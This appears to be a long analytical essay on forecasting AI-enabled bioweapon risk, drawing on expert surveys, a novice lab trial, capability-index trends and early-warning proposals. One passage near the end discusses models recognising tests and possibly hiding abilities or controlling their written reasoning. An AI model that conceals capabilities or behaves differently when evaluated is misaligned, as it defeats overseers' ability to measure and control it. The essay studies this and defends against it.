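None of these witnesses told Congress that the danger was remote or overstated. A Senate hearing in March 2026, titled "Less Hype, More Help", came closer to that position. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes it as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. The industry witnesses presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives. Those benefits could be real without making a biological attack less likely.

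Outside Congress, researchers made a more direct case for lower concern. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) summarises an October 2025 article by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who argue that fears of a biological arms race between states in the near future are overstated. States have struggled to find effective military uses for biological weapons, and advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new weapons programmes. This is a good reason to doubt that AI alone would lead a government to start one. It has much less bearing on Amodei's forecast, because a terrorist or a lone attacker does not need a weapon that is useful to an army.

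### The warning restated in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Transformer quoted in early 2026, he argues that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He worries that there may be many such people and that, given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He adds that AI may also let people with expertise cause destruction on a larger scale.

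Amodei's argument had changed since 2023. In his testimony he concentrated on what models could supply, and said little about how many people would want to use it. Here much of his argument depends on how many people have the motive, and he includes the risk from experts. The passage also replaces "two to three years" with "sooner or later", which sets no date and so can never turn out to be wrong.

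Critics have mostly challenged the evidence for such warnings. In 2023, according to IBJ, sceptics pointed out that exaggerating the power of AI could help companies sell it. Transformer's article, written two and a half years later, says warnings on the scale of Amodei's still rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems.

An early objection was that chatbots could tell people only what they could already find with a search engine. Amodei had tried to answer this in his testimony by focusing on knowledge that is not on Google. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies instead that getting all the information in answer to one question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The trials give each side some support, since AI helped novices much more at a computer than in Active Site's laboratory.

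The disagreement about motive is harder to resolve. David Manheim, founder of a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the few people who want to commit terrorism rarely have deep biological expertise. Amodei could accept this, because he fears that AI will supply the expertise. His conclusion depends on how many malicious people would choose biology once it became easier, and researchers cannot learn this by studying today's experts.

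The charge of self-interested hype has also become harder to assess. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that in June 2026 Amodei joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in calling for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons. They pointed out that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on many questions. Companies that only wanted publicity would have little reason to ask for legal limits on their own products, although large developers can afford to comply with rules that might burden smaller competitors. All three companies also rely on much the same kinds of test, so their agreement does not amount to three independent findings.

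## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

The company heads who called for legislation in June 2026 relied on similar tests and had a stake in the answer. A survey can put the same numerical questions to a wider range of people, including biologists who do not work for AI companies and forecasters whose accuracy has been measured. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two surveys of this kind on AI and biology. In the 2025 survey, most respondents thought models would need years to match a top team of virologists on a test, but a model did so within months. Respondents to a later survey, about the Active Site trial, expected models to help novices in the laboratory far more than the models did.

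### The 2025 survey on epidemic risk

The first survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

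Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios, each assuming a particular AI test result in the first quarter of 2026. This design separates how likely an AI capability is to arrive from how much it would change the risk.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other scenarios produced similar increases. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 essay by an individual forecaster, reports that superforecasters reacted less to the virology result, raising their median only from 0.38% to 0.7%. Their median rose to 3%, compared with 2.3% for the experts, in a scenario where AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make a live virus, helped them obtain the DNA and produced plausible attack plans. The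 superforecasters seem to have given more weight to what people could do than to a test score, though with only 22 of them this could be noise.

The institute also asked how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, those two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. However, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the first measure also requires frontier models to stay closed. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so the 0.4% estimate depends on a rule that would change the industry considerably.

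### A condition that a model had already met

Most experts expected the abilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute then compared models with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best team. Models had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

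The date of the virology result is somewhat uncertain. In May 2026, Hindustan Times described models that scored much higher than o3 as only about level with top teams. The two comparisons may have used different teams or questions. Even if models first matched top teams in 2026, the median forecast was more than four years too late.

Respondents were partly wrong about what models could already do, since models had outperformed the typical virologist in early 2024, well before SecureBio's tests revealed it. A biologist who thought models' capabilities were still low was not necessarily careless to expect slow progress.

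Although a model has now met the condition, the experts' estimate of the risk is probably still below 1.5%. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk given the virology result is 1.5%, a consistent forecaster can give that result a probability of at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. The experts were therefore imagining a surprising result, which would have suggested that AI was advancing quickly in many other ways too. Someone who sees a model pass the test while little else changes may reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked.

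The survey about the Active Site trial offers some support for this. The institute ran it after o3's release, and the median respondent still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. But the respondents were different people, some may not have known about o3's result, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

### Predictions of the Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The table shows the median forecasts. The last column is the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

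| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| Biosecurity experts and virologists together | 20% | 40% | 2.0 times |
| Virologists alone | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled the responses, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest more than 75% of the time, so the order is probably real but far from certain.

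The trial shows clearly that respondents overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it is weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI helps. If 27% of novices could succeed with AI, about 21 of the 77 people in that group should have done so, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would be only about 0.4%. But if 12% could succeed with the internet alone, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so that forecast may have been nearly right. The trial is also too imprecise to rule out that AI doubles the success rate.

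Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

That is a small change for a forecast that had been five times too high, but it is reasonable because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an attack. The institute also counts accidental releases as human-caused, and novices using chatbots would barely affect those releases. Respondents made much larger cuts to their estimates of novices' ability to build a complete virus.

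Recording the predictions beforehand made the trial more informative, because people who had expected a large effect could otherwise have convinced themselves afterwards that they hadn't. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti writes that novices' baseline ability had previously been a major point of disagreement.

### Forecasts of general AI progress

The institute has a longer record of forecasting AI in general. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast dangers to humanity, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

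The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
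| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Across all resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

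The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that began on 20 April 2026, when the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred within three weeks of the round's start. Some panellists may have answered after seeing the result, which would make the medians even less impressive as forecasts.

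Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters added 0.39 points to their average estimate, on a ten-point scale, of how much AI will change society by 2040, and its experts added 0.20. Forecasters also disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts for benchmarks were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030.

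Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. In a public survey with 413 participants, the median forecasts for AI benchmarks at the end of 2025 were about right, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One participant, who reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had slightly overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue. The participants chose to enter the survey, so they probably follow AI closely, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

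### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

These panels underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise and overestimated how quickly AI would help with laboratory work, and no single explanation fits both errors well.

Unfamiliarity with AI explains much of the error in forecasts of AI test results. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, and the enthusiasts in the 2025 public survey did better still, though over a shorter period. But respondents overestimated how much AI helps novices, whereas people who underestimate AI in general should underestimate this too.

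A good part of the laboratory error came from overrating the novices themselves. Suppose each group had known that 6.6% would succeed without AI, but had kept its view of how much AI multiplies success:

| Group | Original forecast with AI | Forecast using the true baseline | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 27% | 15% | 56% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 13% | 26% |
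| Virologists | 40% | 9% | 90% |

This calculation is rough because a ratio of two medians is not the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. Still, it suggests that virologists mostly misjudged how well beginners would do, while superforecasters mostly misjudged how much AI would help. The virologists' forecasts of the trial were the least accurate, but their estimate of AI's effect was the lowest and was close to the 1.4-fold benefit that the trial's combined analysis found for a typical task. Virologists usually meet beginners who have chosen lab work and have a supervisor, so they may have forgotten how hard the work is without a teacher.

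The need to complete all three tasks may also have misled forecasters. A forecaster who gave novices with AI a 65% chance at each task, and treated the tasks as independent, would estimate a 27% chance of completing all three. The 65% estimate would have been good for cell culture but far too high for cloning and virus production.

The remaining error could come from treating test scores as a proxy for practical help. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if a model matched top virologists on a test, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The difference is small and may be noise, but the first estimate should have been well below the second, because helping non-experts make a virus is far stronger evidence of danger. The experts seem to have read a great deal into the test.

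Other evidence available in 2025 also pointed to a large effect. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, people planning how to acquire a weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it, and the median respondent's forecast implied an effect of 2.3 times. Zhang and colleagues later found an even larger gain when novices answered questions at a computer. Anyone who assumed that such gains would carry over to a laboratory would have made roughly the panel's forecast.

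Superforecasters may simply have given lower forecasts on every question. Low forecasts are accurate when little happens, as in the laboratory trial, but not when a trend moves fast, as on the benchmarks. Their better forecasts of the trial are therefore only weak evidence that they understood laboratory work better than virologists did. Practice at forecasting may still have helped. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, notes that practised forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several questions.

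The contrast between the two errors is also based on very little evidence. The biological evidence comes from one test and one trial, and the two surveys used different groups of respondents. A second laboratory trial that found a large effect would completely change the comparison.

### Individual timelines and prediction sites

Surveys about risk in a given year do not say when models will reach a threshold. *AI and Biological Risk* does, with a median date for each of four levels of help:

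| Ability | Median date | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts acquire and deploy known weapons | Already reached | OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat |
| Help novices do the same | Late 2025 | OpenAI took precautions in July 2025, and Anthropic judged that a model had the ability in September 2026 |
| Help experts develop novel weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its model was below CB-2, with some uncertainty |
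| Help novices develop novel weapons | Early 2028 | Open |

The forecast for novices falls between OpenAI's precautionary decision and Anthropic's firmer one, so it was a good forecast of company behaviour. It remains untested as a forecast of what novices can do in a laboratory, because Active Site's participants used slightly older models.

The forecast for novel weapons is harder to score because the essay matched this level to Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026. Given what Anthropic has said about Claude Mythos 5, the forecast looks close to correct under the older definition and premature under the newer one.

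The essay assumed that a model able to complete eight-hour software tasks fairly reliably could probably help experts with novel research. It projected that models would complete such tasks half the time by about April 2026 and 80% of the time by about December. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 50% mark in February. The essay calls software measures very weak proxies for biology, and models' poor judgement in Anthropic's expert exercises supports that caution.

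The essay also quotes odds from prediction sites, some of which are now possible to score.

| Question | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI report a model as High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025? | 65% | Yes, for biology and chemistry | 0.12 |
| Will Anthropic announce that a system is ASL-3 by the end of 2025? | 37% | Disputable | 0.40 if yes, 0.14 if no |
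| Will Anthropic announce that a system is ASL-4 or higher by the end of 2025? | 7% | No | 0.005 |
| Will a model reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2026? | 69% | Yes, by METR's central estimate | 0.10 |

The answer to the ASL-3 question can depend heavily on its verb. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the essay, which postdates GPT-5's release that August, quotes odds of 37%. Either the odds were out of date, or forecasters doubted that a precautionary step would count.

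### How far to trust the risk estimates

The surveys' most quoted figures, the yearly risks of an epidemic, have the least evidence behind them. A median of 0.3% doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the survey about the Active Site trial, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which may reflect both learning and a tendency to move towards the group.

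Breaking the risk into steps makes the assumptions easier to see but does not remove the uncertainty. Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. Its central estimate of the risk from lone attackers helped by much better AI is 1.0% a year, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The 11 reviewers' estimates had a median of 0.6% and a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. Laboratory trials cannot narrow the estimate of how many people would try.

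Another problem in the 2022 tournament is that biological-risk experts were more worried than superforecasters about the largest catastrophe but less worried about a smaller one. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.8% for superforecasters. But the median expert expected no biological attack with 100,000 deaths before 2050, while superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

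Only 14 of the tournament's experts specialised in biological risk, and seven of those completed the final survey. According to Williams, the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with human extinction, and they told a reader that their experts were probably more worried than a typical group of health-security specialists. Choosing different experts could easily have produced a different median.

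Short-term accuracy does not show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 public survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Waiting for outcomes may not help much in judging forecasts either. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. A 50% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not an attack happens, so the outcome could not have shown whether that forecast was good or bad.

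### Forecasts still open

Predictions about future trials are much easier to check. After seeing Active Site's results, the median respondent expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. Both figures are low, given that 6.6% of novices succeeded in 2025 with the internet alone. The respondents may have overcorrected, since expecting little change has been a poor way to forecast AI.

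A repeat study of the same size would be a weak test of the 7% forecast. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, and with 77 people in the AI group, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. If the true rate were 7%, chance could easily produce between two and ten successes, or roughly 3% to 13%.

A large effect would be easy to recognise, and respondents said in advance how it would change their forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded with 2026 models and 5% without them, the median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

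## How far capability trends can date a threshold

Forecasters who distrust a panel's judgement can extend a measured trend instead. They need a scale, a present score, a rate of progress and a level that counts as dangerous:

time to threshold = (threshold level − present level) / rate of progress

The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is now 174, and scores have lately risen about 14 points a year. METR found that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so the table also shows twice that rate. Both thresholds are illustrative.

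| Threshold | Time at 14 points a year | Time at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5 months | under 3 months |
| 200 | 22 months | 11 months |

Nobody knows where a biological threshold lies on this scale, or whether it corresponds to a single score. The assumed threshold affects the forecast date more than the rate of progress does. At 14 points a year, raising the threshold from 180 to 200 delays the date by 17 months, while doubling the rate brings the date for either threshold forward by at most 11 months.

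### Looking for a threshold on the index

Companies' past decisions do not clearly show where a threshold lies on a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In February 2025 Anthropic was confident that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below its threshold for known weapons, but in May it could not say the same of Claude Opus 4. In an early version of the ECI, Opus 4 was less than two points ahead of Sonnet 3.7 when both had the same allowance for reasoning, a gap equal to about six weeks of progress. OpenAI's o3 scored about four points above Opus 4, and OpenAI had placed it below a similar threshold. A forecaster who took Opus 4's score as the danger level would have concluded that o3 had passed it a month earlier, contrary to OpenAI's assessment. Both companies relied on biology tests and expert judgement, which the ECI does not capture.

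The present level of capability is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That seven-point range equals about six months of progress.

Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the rate of progress, or about 11 to 16 ECI points. If that trend continues, the frontier would reach a score of 200 in 20 to 29 months. If the whole frontier sped up as Anthropic did, by METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, it would get there in 7 to 17 months. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

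A forecaster may notice a change of pace too late to use it. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method took two to three months to detect that the pace had doubled under realistic conditions. At 28 points a year, models would take about as long to pass 180.

Long extrapolations also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected a score of 4.4 units, or about 192 ECI points, by October 2028. The same straight-line method, starting from 174 today, gives about 200 for the same month. One year of new models has raised the projection by about seven months' worth of progress.

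### Whether ability has a unit

The calculation assumes that a point represents as much ability at 174 as it did at 130. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has grounds for this assumption, because AI ability has no true unit of measurement. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as a rise from 30°C to 40°C, but equal gains in test scores need not be equal gains in ability. If one student gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that student 50% better.

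The ECI converts benchmark scores into ability with an S-shaped curve, and Lewis points out that the curve determines the size of each step in ability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which spacing is right.

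Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since most reasonable curves give a similar overall picture. A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks to separate the newest models. After 2023, many new benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. By Lewis's estimate, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look like the acceleration seen in 2024. METR's time horizons seem to confirm the acceleration, but they may be distorted in a similar way, since progress appears to speed up just where the shortest tasks give way to longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. If the explanation is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems, because both are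 distorted in the same way.

Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, the increase of 426 between the two models was larger than the total increase from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The choice of scale can change a forecast enormously. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose that still holds:

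- A gain of 14 points multiplies the horizon by 2^(14/5), or about 7, so the past year added about six-sevenths of the present horizon.
- A gain of 26 points, from 174 to 200, multiplies it by 2^(26/5), or about 37.
- If the horizon keeps growing by the same number of hours each year, reaching 37 times its present length takes 36 / (6/7), or about 42 years.

Extending a straight line puts the same threshold 22 months away if capability is measured in ECI points, but 42 years away if it is measured in hours of time horizon. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years, which rules out the second forecast. But past data can't rule out a milder curve in the ECI trend, which could still move the date by many months.

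### What an index can predict

The best reply to Lewis is that an index can be useful without a true unit if it predicts other scores. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject areas. The model abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated account for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

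People can also forecast the index itself. Around March 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 29% probability to a score between 170 and 175, more than to any other range. With less than a month of the year left, the top score so far is in that range.

A prediction for one model on one test can still be far off. In Epoch AI's data, three models with index scores of about 138.6 got 40%, 64% and 73% on the same mathematics competition questions. Biology has less in common with most of the benchmarks in the index than mathematics does. The earlier attempt to predict the UK AI Security Institute's biology scores from general ability could not match both the 2024 and 2025 results.

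Epoch AI accepts part of Lewis's point. It describes the scale as linear "in theory" but warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. Lewis accepts that the measures mostly rank models correctly, and he doesn't object to extending a trend to a chosen level. He objects that the claim about danger depends entirely on the choice of level, which the trend does nothing to support. He recommends forecasting specific outcomes instead of general ability. For biology, that would mean forecasting when novices will complete a particular laboratory task, which also removes the need to place a threshold on the ECI.

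### Chains of steps and single obstacles

Even steady progress can produce sudden jumps in test scores. Between August and December 2024, the best OpenAI model in Epoch AI's data went from GPT-4o to o1, a gain of about 12 index points. The best model's score on the mathematics competition questions rose from 6% to 73%.

Projects with several necessary steps can behave the same way. Suppose a project has five steps, each of which independently succeeds 60% of the time. The whole project succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If each step becomes 90% reliable, the project succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Making each step one and a half times as reliable therefore makes the project more than seven times as likely to succeed.

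The next table shows this on a timeline, assuming that each step's reliability follows the same formula as benchmark scores, with a slope of 2, and that ability grows by 0.55 units a year.

| Time | Each step succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One year before | 33% | 0.4% |
| Start | 60% | 8% |
| One year later | 82% | 37% |
| Two years later | 93% | 70% |
| Three years later | 98% | 89% |

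Few people would succeed in a trial held at the start, and most would succeed in a trial held two years later, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

Anthropic's virus-recovery exercise has a similar structure, because any one of 18 critical failures would ruin a procedure. If the failures were independent and equally likely, about 0.03% of procedures would have none at Claude Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 failures. The share would be about 0.7% at Claude Mythos Preview's average of 4.3, and 15% at 1.8, the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable. The improvement between the two models would therefore add almost no working procedures, but a further improvement of about the same size would add many.

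The model of independent steps leaves out second attempts. If people can repeat each step once, a 60% chance of success at each step becomes 84%, and the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 42%. Second attempts only help if people notice that a step has failed. The model also exaggerates how sudden the change would be, because the same able people tend to succeed at every step, as they did in Active Site's trial.

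Suppose one of the five steps depends on manual skill, equipment or materials that a model cannot provide, and succeeds 10% of the time whichever model people use. Raising the other four steps from 60% to 99% increases the chance of overall success from 1.3% to 9.6%, and no further improvement in them can take it past 10%. The date then depends almost entirely on when that step becomes easier, and a general index contains very little information about that.

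These two pictures lead to different readings of Active Site's trial. If the work is a chain of steps that all improve together, the trial's small gains at many steps could be the early part of a steep rise, and the low completion rate in 2025 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. If one step holds everything back, the obvious candidate is molecular cloning. Only 16% of the AI group succeeded at it, so no more than 16% could have completed all three core tasks, even if everyone had succeeded at the other two. A repeat trial could separate the two explanations. If the steps improve together, success would rise across the tasks and completion would rise sharply, but if cloning is the bottleneck, cell culture might improve while completion stayed low.

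Cloning may not hold novices back for long, because part of the trouble came from wrong DNA sequences, which better models could correct. But the trial did not test access to equipment and materials, large-scale production or release, so it cannot show whether any of these would stop an attacker no matter how good the models became.

### Predicting particular abilities

In 2022, researchers testing language models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, noticed that performance on some tasks jumped abruptly. Others called these "emergent" abilities. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps depend heavily on the scoring rule, and that a sudden change on one measure can be smooth on another (recounted in Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025).

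In the five-step chain, progress looks gradual if each completed step earns partial credit, but sudden if only finishing all five counts. Partial credit therefore gives forecasters an earlier signal, but it does not make the real outcome gradual, because one critical mistake still makes a laboratory procedure fail.

A threshold for biological help is a specific ability, and specific abilities are harder to forecast than average performance. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that training compute predicted average performance across BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks.

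Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Some predicted the score directly from training compute or from a model's release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either a summary of several benchmarks or an Elo rating based on users' choices between two models' answers. The researchers tested each method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points.

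| Starting point | Direct | Through a benchmark summary | Through Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

The best method was off by about 8 points and the worst by about 20. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have recently risen about 10 points a year, so errors of that size would move a predicted date by about ten months to two years. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so forecasts further ahead would probably be less accurate.

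For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, which gave wide ranges. They expected the best AI agents to solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, their central date was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that these dates might be too late because they had fitted the trends mostly to models that predate the shift to reasoning.

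Very hard tests can introduce another error in the same direction. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the scores how far the models are from succeeding. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who defined a biological threshold by such a test would tend to predict a date that is too late.

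Pretraining loss is more regular than benchmark scores, and Kaplan writes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is much less helpful for forecasting specific abilities. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### How measurement shifts the date

A forecast can use the right trend and still miss because the tests do not show a model's full ability. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and practice needed to draw out that ability. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up, while the best public set-up using a model of that name solved 62%. They forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028, 22 months later, with weak elicitation.

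Smaller changes, such as turning on extended reasoning, also matter. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, a difference equivalent to nearly four months of progress.

Better elicitation usually shows that a dangerous ability arrived earlier than first measured, because users may need months to build the tools that reveal it.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than in ordinary use. According to IT之家, newer and larger Claude models have done better on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, but Kaplan cautions that their growing awareness of being tested complicates the result. This evidence concerns behaviour and does not show that any model has hidden an ability in biology. If a model did hide one, its score would understate its ability, and a forecast based on that score would date the threshold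 too late. Evaluators could look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but Kaplan also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there when asked.

Trials with people take time to publish, and models improve in the meantime. Active Site took six months to publish its results. Frontier models would gain about 7 ECI points in that time at a rate of 14 points a year, or 14 points at twice that rate. A forecaster therefore has to extrapolate from the trial even to estimate what current models can do.

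### Proposed early-warning methods

Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that by the time researchers understand a risk rigorously, it may already be too high. Researchers and developers have therefore proposed ways to act before anyone can date a threshold precisely.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a series of intermediate limits. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit not to pass a given level of loss, or of some other measure, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal was mainly about AI systems building their successors without human oversight, but the same idea could apply to biology. Developers would have to respond at several points instead of arguing about a single threshold.

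Choosing what to measure is difficult. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Developers might also respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan would rather use several measures together, including benchmarks run after all training is complete, and have outside auditors work inside the companies.

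For biology, a warning level based on what people can do would be closer to the concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without a model. A company could set a warning level at partial success. In the five-step example, a warning at 8% success would come a year before success reached 37%, or six months before if progress were twice as fast. But if one step holds the project back, people could pass the early levels years before any real danger, and repeated false alarms would make the next warning easier to ignore.

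A safety margin deals with delay directly. The margin has to be at least as large as the progress that models will make before safeguards are ready:

margin = rate of progress × total delay

Suppose the next trial starts in six months, its results take another six, and new safeguards take three more. Over those 15 months, frontier models would gain 17.5 points at a rate of 14 a year, or 35 points at 28 a year. A company with a model at 174 would therefore need to start now if the threshold were at 191 or below, or at 209 or below if the rate of progress had doubled. Building the safeguards beforehand would cut this margin by 3.5 or 7 points, which supports Luca Righetti's advice, in an essay for METR, to build them early.

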